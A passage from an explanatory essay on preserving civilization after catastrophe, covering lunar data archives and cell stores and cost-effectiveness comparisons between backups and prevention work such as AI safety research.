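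Some places on Earth may also be suitable. Fossils in rock have preserved the shapes of insects and dinosaurs for more than 100 million years. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest putting copies in nuclear waste repositories such as Onkalo in Finland, which is about 420 metres down in ancient rock. Adding a message would be cheap because the tunnels already exist, but a future species would need a reason to dig there.

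### A store for people living on the Moon

The data store that Ezell and colleagues propose for lunar settlers would start with a large collection from Earth and receive updates by laser. These are their estimates in terabytes, rounded:

| Material | Initial store | Added each year |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 60 | 6.7 |
| Journal articles | 85 | 4 |
| Films | 1,080 | 30 |
| Genetic information | 8,700 | No estimate |
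| Satellite images of Earth | 750, covering one month | 9,000 |

The total is about 10,700 terabytes, and more than four fifths of it is genetic information. Ezell and colleagues calculated the genetic portion by multiplying the number of catalogued species by the size of the human genome, and then by 10 to allow for genetic diversity. Biologists have sequenced only a small fraction of those species, so most of this data does not exist yet. The non-genetic data would fit on about 50 of today's largest hard disks.

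For the updates, Ezell and colleagues assume a laser link running constantly at 622 megabits a second, a rate they say NASA has already achieved. In NASA's 2013 test, however, that was the speed from a spacecraft orbiting the Moon down to Earth. The speed in the other direction, which an archive would need, was only 20 megabits a second. The difference matters a lot for some of the contents:

| Link speed | Capacity in a year | New books, articles and films (41 terabytes) | New satellite images (9,000 terabytes) |
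|---|---|---|---|
| 622 megabits a second | About 2,450 terabytes | 1.7 per cent of capacity | 3.7 times capacity |
| 20 megabits a second | About 79 terabytes | 52 per cent of capacity | 114 times capacity |

Their main conclusion therefore still holds after the correction. The slower link could carry all the new books, articles and films if there were enough ground stations to keep it running when some were under cloud or had the Moon below the horizon. The satellite images would need a much faster link. NASA's *Moon Base User’s Guide* (2026) sets a target of more than 500 megabits a second for communications at its planned base.

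The people are a much harder requirement. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that recovery would depend on how self-sufficient the settlers were, and on their having spacecraft, energy, manufacturing and essential resources. NASA announced its base in March 2026, and NASA's *Moon Base* (2026) divides the work into three periods:

| Period | Planned landings | Cargo | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 2029 | 21 | About 4 tonnes | First crewed mission to the base |
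| 2029 to 2032 | 24 | About 60 tonnes | Visits about twice a year |
| From 2032 | 28 | About 150 tonnes | Continuous presence |

The 73 landings would deliver about 214 tonnes in total, roughly half the mass of the International Space Station. Designing and building that station took 37 shuttle flights and more than $100 billion, according to NASA. Its crew still depends on cargo from Earth. The plans for the Moon include regular deliveries of food, clothing, water, gases and spare parts. NASA also wants to practise operating independently of Earth, but a few months of practice would not make a base self-sufficient.

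Howell (2026), in *Staffing the moon base*, reports on a simulation of lunar crews. In its worst case, four astronauts had a resupply window of only one month and faced a moderate to high chance of trouble from the environment. Four people eat about 2.6 tonnes of packaged food a year, so a base could store enough for several years if NASA gave up other cargo. But it could not store replacements for every pump and circuit board, and four people could not start a lasting population.

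Larger settlements would do better, but they are further in the future. Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that a colony of 10 to 100 people might serve as a refuge for 5 to 10 years. They cite costs ranging from more than $1 trillion down to $10 billion if new technology made the colony much cheaper. They also think people could survive most of the relevant catastrophes in refuges on Earth.

A small crew could still make some use of an archive if it had a spacecraft ready to return to Earth. The astronauts could carry a drive or a box of microfilm home in the capsule, which would avoid the retrieval problem. They would have to land without help, perhaps in an ocean, and then find people who lacked the data but could use it. A few kilograms of printed manuals in the capsule would probably be more valuable than 10,000 terabytes on the Moon.

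### What has reached the Moon so far

Unlike most proposals for lunar archives, the Arch Mission Foundation's libraries have flown. Its first was a quartz disc of Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, which went into orbit around the Sun in 2018 in the glove compartment of Elon Musk's car. Arch Mission Foundation's *The Billion Year Archive* describes the whole programme as having the "potential to guarantee that our species and civilization will never be lost". Its record on the Moon is more modest:

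| Date | Spacecraft | Archive | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Beresheet | Arch library, 30 million pages | Crashed on the Moon; survival of the library presumed |
| January 2024 | Peregrine | Arch library, over 60 million pages | Burned up over the South Pacific |
| February 2024 | Odysseus | Arch library, 16 layers of nickel | Landed; arrival confirmed |
| February 2024 | Odysseus | Lonestar, data-transfer test | Test completed |
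| March 2025 | Athena | Lonestar, 8-terabyte drive | Landed on its side; lander soon lost power |

Beresheet's library was a 100-gram stack of 25 nickel discs, each 40 micrometres thick. The top four held tiny pages readable through a microscope, including instructions for decoding the rest. According to Arch Mission Foundation's *The Lunar Library I (SpaceIL, 2019)*, the other 21 held more than 100 gigabytes of compressed data, including the English Wikipedia and tens of thousands of books. By size alone, the library met Turchin and Denkenberger's minimum for a message to another species, but nobody buried it or built a beacon.

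Beresheet's main engine failed during the descent. The Times of Israel's *Lunar library* reports that engineers believed the spacecraft hit the ground at 500 kilometres an hour. LROC, the team that runs the camera on NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, says it struck at a low angle, about 1,000 metres per second (3,600 kilometres an hour) faster than intended. If that is right, the crash had more than 50 times as much energy as it would have had at 500 kilometres an hour.

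Nova Spivack, co-founder of the Arch Mission Foundation, has expressed different degrees of confidence about whether the library survived. He told The Times of Israel that it was "hard to know how the stack fared", though he thought it had a high chance of being intact. But in *My Lunar Library has Landed*, he states as fact that at least 60,000 images and pages survived. The foundation now says on its website that the library is "believed to be intact".

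The reasoning behind this belief is partly sound. Spivack argued that the crash was not hot enough to melt the discs and that the library had probably been thrown clear, according to Smithsonian Magazine. At 1,000 metres per second, each kilogram of nickel has about 500 kilojoules of kinetic energy. Melting a kilogram of nickel from room temperature takes about twice that, so the impact alone should not have melted the discs. It could still have torn, bent or scattered them, since each is thinner than most human hairs. A page might be legible on a crumpled disc, but the digital data would be much harder to recover.

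Somebody would have to visit the site to confirm that anything survived, because the library is the size of a DVD and each pixel in the sharpest orbital images covers about half a metre of ground.

Even an intact library might not last as long as its makers expect. Spivack says it could last up to six billion years. If nickel eroded as fast as lunar rock, an exposed stack one millimetre thick would wear away in about 2.5 to 5 million years at the rates Turchin and Denkenberger quote. Soil might cover and protect the stack, but could also hide it. In 2016 Emerson Speyerer and colleagues compared pictures of the Moon taken at different times and estimated that debris from new craters churns the top two centimetres of soil in about 81,000 years.

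The Arch Mission's next attempt, aboard Peregrine, did not reach the Moon's surface. TechSpot's *The Odysseus lunar lander's payload included a 30-million page library* attributes Peregrine's failure to a fuel leak. Arch Mission Foundation's *The Lunar Library II (Astrobotic, 2024)* says the spacecraft returned to Earth "after orbiting the Moon", but it never entered lunar orbit.

The library on Odysseus is the foundation's clearest success. The lander touched down on 22 February 2024, tipped onto its side and kept sending data for several days. Arch Mission Foundation's *Galactic Legacy Archive (Intuitive Machines, 2024)* lists among the contents the English Wikipedia, data from the Long Now Foundation's language project and the secrets of David Copperfield's magic tricks. The discs are very probably intact, because the lander survived, but nobody has inspected them. Astrobotic (2025) announced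 another nickel archive for its next lander, Griffin-1.

Lonestar Data Holdings, a company in Florida, wants governments and businesses to keep spare copies of current data on the Moon, beyond the reach of disasters on Earth. In a test, it sent short documents to the Odysseus lander and back. It then put a small solid-state drive on the Athena lander and reported successful tests during the flight, but nobody could read the drive from Earth once Athena lost power. Customers would depend on a powered spacecraft and a working ground station, so the service could help after the loss of a data centre but not after a collapse of civilization.

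The French-led project Sanctuary on the Moon has not flown yet. CNRS News' *Reaching for the Moon for the sake of humanity* (2024) describes a 1.4-kilogram capsule with 24 discs of artificial sapphire, each able to hold the equivalent of 2,500 pages. In September 2023 NASA agreed to carry it on a commercial lander, with launch scheduled for 2027. Nine discs were almost full by June 2024. The contents include mathematics, human anatomy, World Heritage sites and the genomes of a man and a woman, mostly as pictures visible to the naked eye or with a magnifying glass.

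Those pictures would help a reader who shared no language with the makers. But 24 discs hold at most 60,000 pages, far less than the 100-gigabyte minimum. The project makes more sense as a cultural record than as a way to recreate humanity.

The Arch Mission also keeps libraries on Earth, including one in a lava tube in Hawaii and one in an underground research centre at Hagerbach, Switzerland. Survivors could reach these on foot, so a planner interested in recovery should pay more attention to them than to the copies on the Moon.

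### Frozen cells on the Moon

Beresheet also carried human cells, plant cells and thousands of dried tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive harsh conditions. Spivack did not expect them to stay alive. In BGR's *Crashed Israeli Lunar Lander Left A Bunch Of Microscopic 'Water Bears'* (2019), he says cells are unlikely to survive on the Moon without much more protection from radiation, though scientists might one day extract their DNA.

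Two later proposals aim to keep cells alive. One, put forward in 2021 by a University of Arizona team led by the engineer Jekan Thanga, would store frozen seeds, spores, sperm and eggs in lava tubes, which are tunnels left by ancient volcanoes. The rock would shield the cells from radiation. The tunnels are at about −25°C, but the team wants to keep some samples as cold as −196°C, so the ark would need constant solar-powered refrigeration. If the machinery failed, the cells would warm up and die, as they would in a neglected tank on Earth.

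In 2024, Mary Hagedorn of the Smithsonian Institution and colleagues proposed a way around this problem in the journal *BioScience*. They would store frozen animal skin cells in permanently shadowed craters near the lunar south pole. According to NASA, temperatures there fall as low as −203°C, which is colder than liquid nitrogen. A store there would need neither nitrogen nor electricity to stay cold.

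The exact site matters for samples meant to last 100 million years. Turchin and Denkenberger say these must stay below −196°C, and that a rise of 10 degrees would make them decay about 100 times as fast. They recommend the crater Shackleton but put its temperature at −185 to −183°C, which is warmer than their own limit. They say other craters are much colder, including one near the north pole at about −247°C. The difference would hardly matter for an archive meant to last centuries, because chemical decay is extremely slow at all these temperatures.

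Radiation is a more serious limit. China's Chang'e 4 lander measured about 0.12 gray a year on the lunar surface, mainly from cosmic rays. A gray is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a sudden dose of four or five usually kills a person who gets no treatment. A sample on the surface would absorb that much in about 40 years. A frozen cell can't repair the damage as it occurs, though freezing stops some of the reactions through which radiation harms living cells. Several metres of soil would block most of the cosmic rays.

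Soil would not protect cells from the radioactive potassium inside them. In human tissue, this potassium delivers about 0.00017 gray a year, which adds up to 1.7 gray after 10,000 years and 17,000 gray after 100 million years. Manufacturers sterilize medical equipment with about 25,000 gray. A bank of living cells might therefore last for thousands of years, but the cells could not survive long enough to reach a successor civilization. Turchin and Denkenberger accept this and hope only that another species could analyse the remains.

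Cost depends mostly on the number of samples. The Arizona team wanted 50 from each of 6.7 million species and estimated that this would take about 250 rocket launches. If each sample and its container weighed two grams, the total would be 670 tonnes, more than three times the cargo in NASA's current plan. At the same weight per sample, a pilot store of 10,000 would weigh 20 kilograms and cost about £24 million to deliver at the price Turchin and Denkenberger quote. The container for the whole store, the robot to place it and the equipment to keep it cold during the journey would cost extra. Engineers would also have to develop machinery for the dark craters, since NASA still lists mechanisms that work in lunar shadow without heaters among the technologies it needs.

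Even then, only a society with both spaceflight and advanced biology could recover the cells and turn them into animals. The store would help most if a war or long power failure destroyed the main frozen collections on Earth but left rockets and laboratories intact. Duplicate tanks on several continents would protect against many of the same losses at much lower cost, as long as someone kept filling them with liquid nitrogen.

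## How much to spend on backups rather than on prevention

A funder could pay for a backup, on Earth or on the Moon, or spend the same money on making a catastrophe less likely. The usual measure for comparing the two is how much each dollar lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe.

### A simple model

For a backup, three numbers determine the answer:

benefit = chance of collapse × chance of never recovering × share of that chance the backup removes

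All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the chance of collapse is 5 per cent, survivors would have a 10 per cent chance of never recovering, and a $10 million backup would lower that second chance by a hundredth, from 10 to 9.9 per cent. The backup would then lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.005 percentage points. Suppose $100 million of AI safety research would lower the same risk by 0.01 points. If further backups were as effective per dollar as the first, $100 million of them would lower it by 0.05 points, five times as much as the research.

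If the backup removed 0.01 per cent of the chance instead of 1 per cent, the ranking would reverse:

| Chance of collapse | Chance of never recovering | Share the backup removes | Benefit per $100 million | Compared with the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 10 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.05 points | 5 times |
| 5 per cent | 10 per cent | 0.2 per cent | 0.01 points | Equal |
| 5 per cent | 10 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 0.0005 points | One twentieth |
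| 5 per cent | 3 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.015 points | 1.5 times |
| 5 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.00005 points | One 200th |

The last two rows use the two ends of Rodriguez's range for the chance of never recovering. *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*, a post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, also judges recovery much more likely than not. But it calls the probability highly uncertain, partly because no catastrophe in recent centuries has killed more than about 5 per cent of the world's population.

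Nobody has measured the share of failed recoveries that a backup would prevent, but a planner can estimate it by multiplying three figures. If 5 per cent of failed recoveries would happen because survivors lacked something the backup holds, survivors have a 40 per cent chance of finding it, and those who find it have a 50 per cent chance of using it successfully, the share is 1 per cent. A restore test can improve the last two estimates for perhaps a few thousand dollars. It makes sense to run one before committing $10 million, since the results could change the ranking.

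Estimates for prevention vary just as widely. By one published benchmark, the least valuable grant that the funder Open Philanthropy would make reduces risk by about 0.00005 percentage points per $100 million, 1/200 of the invented figure for AI safety research. To match that, the backup would have to remove only 0.001 per cent of the chance of never recovering.

The comparison changes if the prevention project is meant to stop a collapse, for example by making nuclear war less likely. Its long-term benefit then also depends on the chance of never recovering, so that chance cancels out of the comparison. In the model, cutting the chance of collapse by 1 per cent, from 5 to 4.95 per cent, is worth the same as cutting the chance of never recovering by 1 per cent. But prevention, unlike a backup, would also save people from the collapse itself. If a collapse killed four billion people, this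 cut in its likelihood would prevent two million deaths on average.

The model also leaves out faster recovery. The EA Forum user ewu, who asked readers there about burying books on how to restart civilization, guessed that this would be the more common benefit. Suppose that, after a collapse, a $10 million backup had a 1 per cent chance of bringing recovery forward by ten years for 100 million people. With a 5 per cent chance of collapse, that is an average of 500,000 person-years of earlier recovery, at $20 each. This low price counts future benefits as fully as present ones. If the people lived 200 years from now, a government that discounted future benefits at 3 per cent a year would value each person-year at about a 370th of one today, raising the effective price to around $7,400.

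### Food and electricity compared with AI safety

No one seems to have published a comparable estimate for an archive or a seed vault. The closest estimates are in two studies of preparations for losing food or electricity. Three of their four authors work with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that researches such preparations.

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, examined foods that people could produce with little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. They estimated cost-effectiveness by multiplying together the chance of a catastrophe while the preparations were still useful, the share of humanity's long-term value it would destroy, and the share of that loss the preparations would avert, then dividing by the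 cost. Because every input was uncertain, they ran the calculation on 32,000 combinations of values drawn from plausible ranges. One version of the model took several inputs from a survey of researchers, and the other used inputs from Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

In a rough calculation using the survey version's average inputs, a 0.6 per cent yearly chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia adds up to about 12 per cent over 20 years. If such a war would destroy 42 per cent of the future's value, and preparations costing about $80 million would avert 30 per cent of that loss, the preparations would save about 1.5 per cent of the future's value in expectation.

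For AI safety, the inputs imply a risk of about 5 per cent. Denkenberger and colleagues assumed that 500 researchers would eventually work on the problem, at a career cost of $6 million each, or $3 billion in total. They also assumed that doubling this effort would avert 3 per cent of the bad outcomes. Another $3 billion would therefore reduce the risk by 0.16 percentage points, or about 0.005 points per $100 million. They roughly tripled this figure because the first additions would do more than the average and each new researcher would attract others. The result, about 0.017 points per $100 million, is close to the invented figure in the simple model.

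These quick multiplications suggest that food preparation is about 100 times as good per dollar. The full simulation gives a smaller gap, probably because the average of a very wide range depends heavily on a few extreme draws. A companion paper, *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021), used the same method for solar storms, cyberattacks and other events that could shut down industry. One version used a poll of people at an effective altruism conference, and Sandberg again supplied the other version.

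| Preparation and version | Next dollar at the time | Average over the programme | Last dollar of the programme | Confidence that the last dollar beats AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, survey | 400 times as good as AI safety | 20 times | 6 times | 84 per cent |
| Food, Sandberg | 100 times | 10 times | 4 times | 93 per cent |
| Electricity, poll | 5,000 times | 100 times | 20 times | 88 per cent |
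| Electricity, Sandberg | 20 times | 0.2 times | 0.05 times | 50 per cent |

The calculation assumes that each doubling of spending brings the same benefit, so a dollar does far more good when little has been spent. The next dollar looks so good because people had spent less than $1 million on preparing these foods for a catastrophe, and less than $100,000 on preparing for the loss of industry.

The confidence figures can be misleading. In Sandberg's version of the electricity study, the average dollar has a 76 per cent chance of doing more good than a dollar spent on AI safety, but on average it does a fifth as much. AI safety has the higher average because it has a small chance of being enormously valuable. A funder who wants the largest expected benefit should use the ratios of average benefit.

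### How the inputs decide the answer

The two versions of the electricity study have the same structure but disagree about whether the whole programme would be a better buy than AI safety. The difference comes from the inputs:

| Average input | Poll version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of losing nearly all industry | 0.3 per cent | 0.09 per cent |
| Years the preparations stay useful | 25 | 20 |
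| Long-term value lost | 16 per cent | 7 per cent |
| Share of the loss averted | 40 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Cost | $30 million | $50 million |

Leaving smaller disasters aside, the poll version gives a benefit of 0.48 points for $30 million, and Sandberg's version gives 0.004 points for $50 million. The benefit per dollar is therefore about 200 times larger in the poll version. The largest part of this difference comes from the share of the loss averted, the same kind of number that reversed the ranking in the simple model.

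The evidence for that share is thin. The poll followed a presentation at the conference, and people chose among broad ranges, the highest being 10 to 100 per cent. For the food study, ALLFED sent its survey to 32 researchers, and eight replied. Four of the eight were affiliated with ALLFED, and two had co-written the paper. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made food preparation look better.

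They also tested how many inputs had to be unfavourable at once before AI safety became the better use of the next dollar. It took three or five for food, and seven or four for electricity. The check is useful, but they took each unfavourable value from the range they had already chosen, so it could not show whether that range was wrong.

Evaluators for The Unjournal, a project that commissions public reviews of research, gave *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* overall scores of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. The harshest evaluator objected that a mediocre case for resilient foods could look excellent beside a poor case for AI safety, and said the paper should have compared resilient foods with doing nothing. This evaluator also criticized the lack of a discount rate and called it "prima facie absurd" that about $86 million could remove so much of the damage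 from a nuclear war.

Denkenberger and colleagues replied that their cost estimate was probably too low and that they had since raised it. They had chosen AI safety for comparison because many people consider AI the greatest existential risk, and they did not mean to redirect its funding. In a summary of the electricity study, they write that AI safety is more important overall and should receive more money in total.

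### Why an archive is a different purchase

These results do not carry over to most backups. Preparations for growing food without sunlight could prevent a collapse, because they would be useful within months of a nuclear war, when most people were still alive and much of industry still worked. An archive helps only after a collapse, so we cannot credit it with the 30 per cent of the loss that the survey attributed to food preparation.

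The electricity programme comes closer to a backup. Denkenberger and colleagues would spend about $5 million on ten large shortwave radio stations and 4,000 receivers with backup power. Each receiver, connected to a laptop and printer, could print instructions on safe water, keeping warm, making farm tools from scrap, and converting a car so that an animal could pull it. They estimate that 80 per cent of the world's people would be within a day's walk (about 40 kilometres) of a receiver. Untrained people would test the instructions first, and governments would plan where to move people who could not get food or water.

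A sealed vault doesn't provide radio stations, relocation plans or a fast response. But writing and testing instructions takes about the same work whether someone prints them now or after a disaster. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest starting by collecting instructions for hand and animal-drawn farm tools and giving them to some governments and radio owners. The practical pages of a knowledge backup could also serve as these instructions, so they are a better early purchase than an archive meant only for distant descendants.

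Beckstead similarly guessed that making farming and industry more resilient would do more than training a few people in refuges to rebuild. Storing seeds is a partial exception, because genebanks also use the seed vault after ordinary disasters.

### What has changed in AI since the studies

The food study mentions GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as a sign that AI was becoming more general. AI has advanced enormously since then, and some experts' estimates of the risk were already higher than the study's. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, lists several. Ord put the existential risk from AI at 10 per cent over a century, and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put it above 10 per cent by 2070. In a 2022 survey, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment.

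Researchers have also come to expect powerful AI sooner. In the 2022 survey, they gave even odds of machines outperforming human workers at every task by 2059. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, the date was 2047. This matters because advanced AI would probably end a backup's usefulness, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better ways to survive a disaster.

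Funding has grown too. Denkenberger and colleagues estimated spending on AI safety at about $10 million a year. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute alone had about £66 million a year, and AI companies also employ safety researchers. The studies allowed for growth by valuing AI safety as if $3 billion had already been spent on it, but the eventual total could be much larger.

Some of these changes favor food and others favor AI safety. In the survey version, the last dollar spent on food did six times as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety. If the AI risk were twice as high, the ratio would fall to three. If advanced AI also cut the useful life of food preparations from 20 years to 5, it would fall to 0.75, making AI safety the better buy. But if total spending on AI safety also reached $9 billion instead of $3 billion, an extra dollar there would do only a third as much good, and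 the ratio would rise to about 2.3. Planners should not quote the published ratios as if they were current.

### Spending on several layers of defence

A funder can split money among several options rather than put it all into the one with the best estimate. In 2020 Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg proposed dividing defences against extinction into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from growing to a global scale, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. For an engineered pandemic, these might be laboratory safety, rapid vaccines and isolated refuges. A backup would belong to the resilience layer if that layer also covered preventing a permanent collapse.

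A catastrophe has to get past all three layers, so the overall risk is the product of its chances of getting past each one. If those chances are 20, 10 and 5 per cent, the overall risk is 0.1 per cent. *Defense in depth*, an online reference entry, explains that halving any one of them halves the total, in this case to 0.05 per cent. Cutting the last chance from 5 to 2.5 per cent therefore reduces the overall risk as much as cutting the first from 20 to 10 per cent, although the change looks much smaller.

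The case for spreading money across layers is stronger when each layer becomes steadily harder to improve. Suppose there are three layers, and the first $10 million spent on any of them halves the risk there, but halving it again costs another $20 million. A funder with $30 million could cut the total risk to a quarter by improving one layer twice, or to an eighth by improving each layer once.

The layers may cost very different amounts to improve, so Denkenberger and colleagues go too far when they infer from the framework that equal funding is usually best. If $10 million halves the first chance but lowers the last by only 0.01 per cent, nearly all the money should go to prevention. The balance also depends on the threat. A backup has almost no effect against a hostile AI in control of the world, however much is spent on it.

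Success at one layer also makes the others less valuable. Shulman and Thornley give an invented example in which an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and then a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer research that halves the first chance reduces the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. An early-warning system that halves the second chance would also reduce it by 0.5 points on its own, but by only 0.25 points once the research is safer. Similarly, a programme that halved the chance of collapse would halve the value of every backup.

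### Refuges as goods for future generations

Most of the arguments so far give great weight to people who do not exist yet. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on prevention even if they count only the people alive today. They consider a set of American measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and assume that these would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

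1. Five billion deaths among nine billion people would give each American a 5 in 9 chance of dying.
2. Lowering the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 points would save about 181,500 of 330 million Americans on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US transport department uses, that is worth about $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years, it is worth $646 billion, still well above the cost.

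The 0.1-point figure is a judgement, and the result depends on it. At 0.06 points, the measures would be worth about $388 billion, slightly less than they would cost. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

Refuges would do badly on this test because they would save only a small part of the population. Shulman and Thornley call them "pure longtermist goods", meaning goods that do little for people now but improve humanity's long-term prospects. They propose that governments fund such goods according to what citizens would pay for moral reasons. American agencies have already counted this willingness to pay, as when the Justice Department considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year for refuges, the annual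 budget could reach $1.65 billion.

The $5 is hypothetical. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23 per cent of people judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly caused it. The share rose to 50 per cent when people were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they were asked to imagine a very good future. This suggests that arguments about the future can persuade people, but it doesn't show that people would pay for a bunker, let alone an archive.

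The argument works for backups on a much smaller scale. The Svalbard vault's yearly running costs would be about a third of a cent per American, and a government can justify much of that cost by the vault's ordinary uses, without appealing to future generations. A clay library for readers 1,000 years from now is much closer to a pure longtermist good, and its supporters would need to find out how much citizens would pay for it.

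### Whether the money really competes

A dollar for a backup costs prevention a dollar only if the funder would otherwise have spent it on prevention. Most of the money behind existing backups comes from people with other aims:

| Project | Amount | Main source | Could it easily go to AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svalbard Global Seed Vault | About €1 million a year | Norway's agriculture ministry and the Crop Trust | No |
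| Arctic Code Vault | No public figure | GitHub, a software company | Possibly, but through a different budget |
| Memory of Mankind | No public figure | Partly people who buy their own tablets | No |
| ALLFED | Appealed for $800,000 in 2025 | Donors, many of them concerned with global catastrophes | Yes |
| AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year in 2025 | British government | Already there |
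| The Alignment Project, a research fund | £15 million at its launch in 2025, £27 million by early 2026 | Governments, companies and charities | Already there |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for AI safety research | About $40 million | Private philanthropy | Already there |

If Norway closed the seed vault, its agriculture ministry would probably spend the savings on farming. Someone who pays to have a wedding recorded on a ceramic tablet is choosing between the tablet and a photo album. Since the money probably wouldn't go to AI safety research in either case, it is more useful to judge these projects by how well they do their own job for the price than by how they compare with AI safety.

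ALLFED's case is different because its donors may also support work on pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also different because it can spend the same money on other causes. Such a foundation should compare a new archive directly with its next-best grant.

Many cases lie between these extremes. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a backup and would otherwise have given $1 million to AI safety and $9 million to an art museum. At the rate in the simple model, the $1 million would have reduced risk by 0.0001 points. To make up for that loss, the backup would have to remove only 0.02 per cent of the chance of never recovering, compared with 0.2 per cent if all $10 million had come from AI safety. Planners can therefore make a much stronger case for a backup by raising money from people who would never have funded prevention.

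Attention shifts between backups and prevention more easily than government budgets do. A minister has few hours for unlikely disasters, and a newspaper may run only one story about the end of the world in a month. Few specialists can review an archive for dangerous biological information, and their time might do more good preventing a pandemic. But few seed curators, potters or linguists would otherwise work on AI or nuclear policy, so a backup that relies mainly on their skills takes less from prevention than you would expect from its budget.

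### Whether a backup weakens the will to prevent

People might work less hard to prevent a collapse if they believed that a backup would let civilization recover. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when something limits the damage. A small increase in the chance of collapse would cancel the benefit of a backup. In the simple model, the $10 million backup cuts the chance of never recovering by 1 per cent. If its existence raised the chance of collapse by about 1 per cent, from 5 to 5.05 per cent, the two effects would cancel out, and the extra collapse risk would also mean more expected deaths. If the backup cut the chance of never recovering by only 0.01 per cent, an increase in collapse risk a hundred times smaller would cancel its benefit.

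The food study makes a rough estimate of moral hazard from the history of nuclear weapons. In the 1980s, research on nuclear winter raised the expected death toll of a nuclear war about tenfold, from hundreds of millions to billions. Arsenals fell by around 20 per cent while the Cold War was still on, and Mikhail Gorbachev later cited these studies as one reason for the Soviet cuts. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that the possible damage fell by about 10 per cent, because the least important weapons would have gone first. They divide this by the roughly 1,000 per cent increase in expected harm to get a sensitivity of 0.01, and infer that food preparations would lose about 1 per cent of their benefit to moral hazard. The survey version uses 4 per cent to allow for uncertainty, and Sandberg's uses 0.4 per cent, partly because the Soviet Union was also running out of money.

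One episode with several causes is weak evidence, and in it people became more frightened, whereas the worry about backups is that they will make people less frightened. Denkenberger and colleagues could not tell whether a backup plan for the loss of electricity would make that loss more or less likely. Officials might put less effort into protecting the power grid if they knew of the plan, but terrorists hoping to destroy civilization might give up if they expected it to survive, so they set the average effect at zero.

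A related experiment found no sign of complacency. In 2016 Christine Merk and colleagues told some participants in Germany about a proposal to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, then let participants spend money on offsetting carbon emissions. Those who had heard about the technology bought more offsets than those who had not. The proposal may have alarmed them, and a vault built for the end of civilization could alarm people too, as Harvard's microfilm planners feared.

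Political leaders might still react differently from volunteers in an experiment, particularly if they had a place in a refuge. A box of seeds or manuals is unlikely to make a leader feel as safe, since it wouldn't protect anyone from the war. The danger is greater when a project promises too much, as the Arch Mission Foundation does when it talks of a "guarantee" that civilization will never be lost. Anyone who believed this could come to see prevention as optional. Builders can avoid most of this risk by saying plainly how many people would die before anyone opened the archive.
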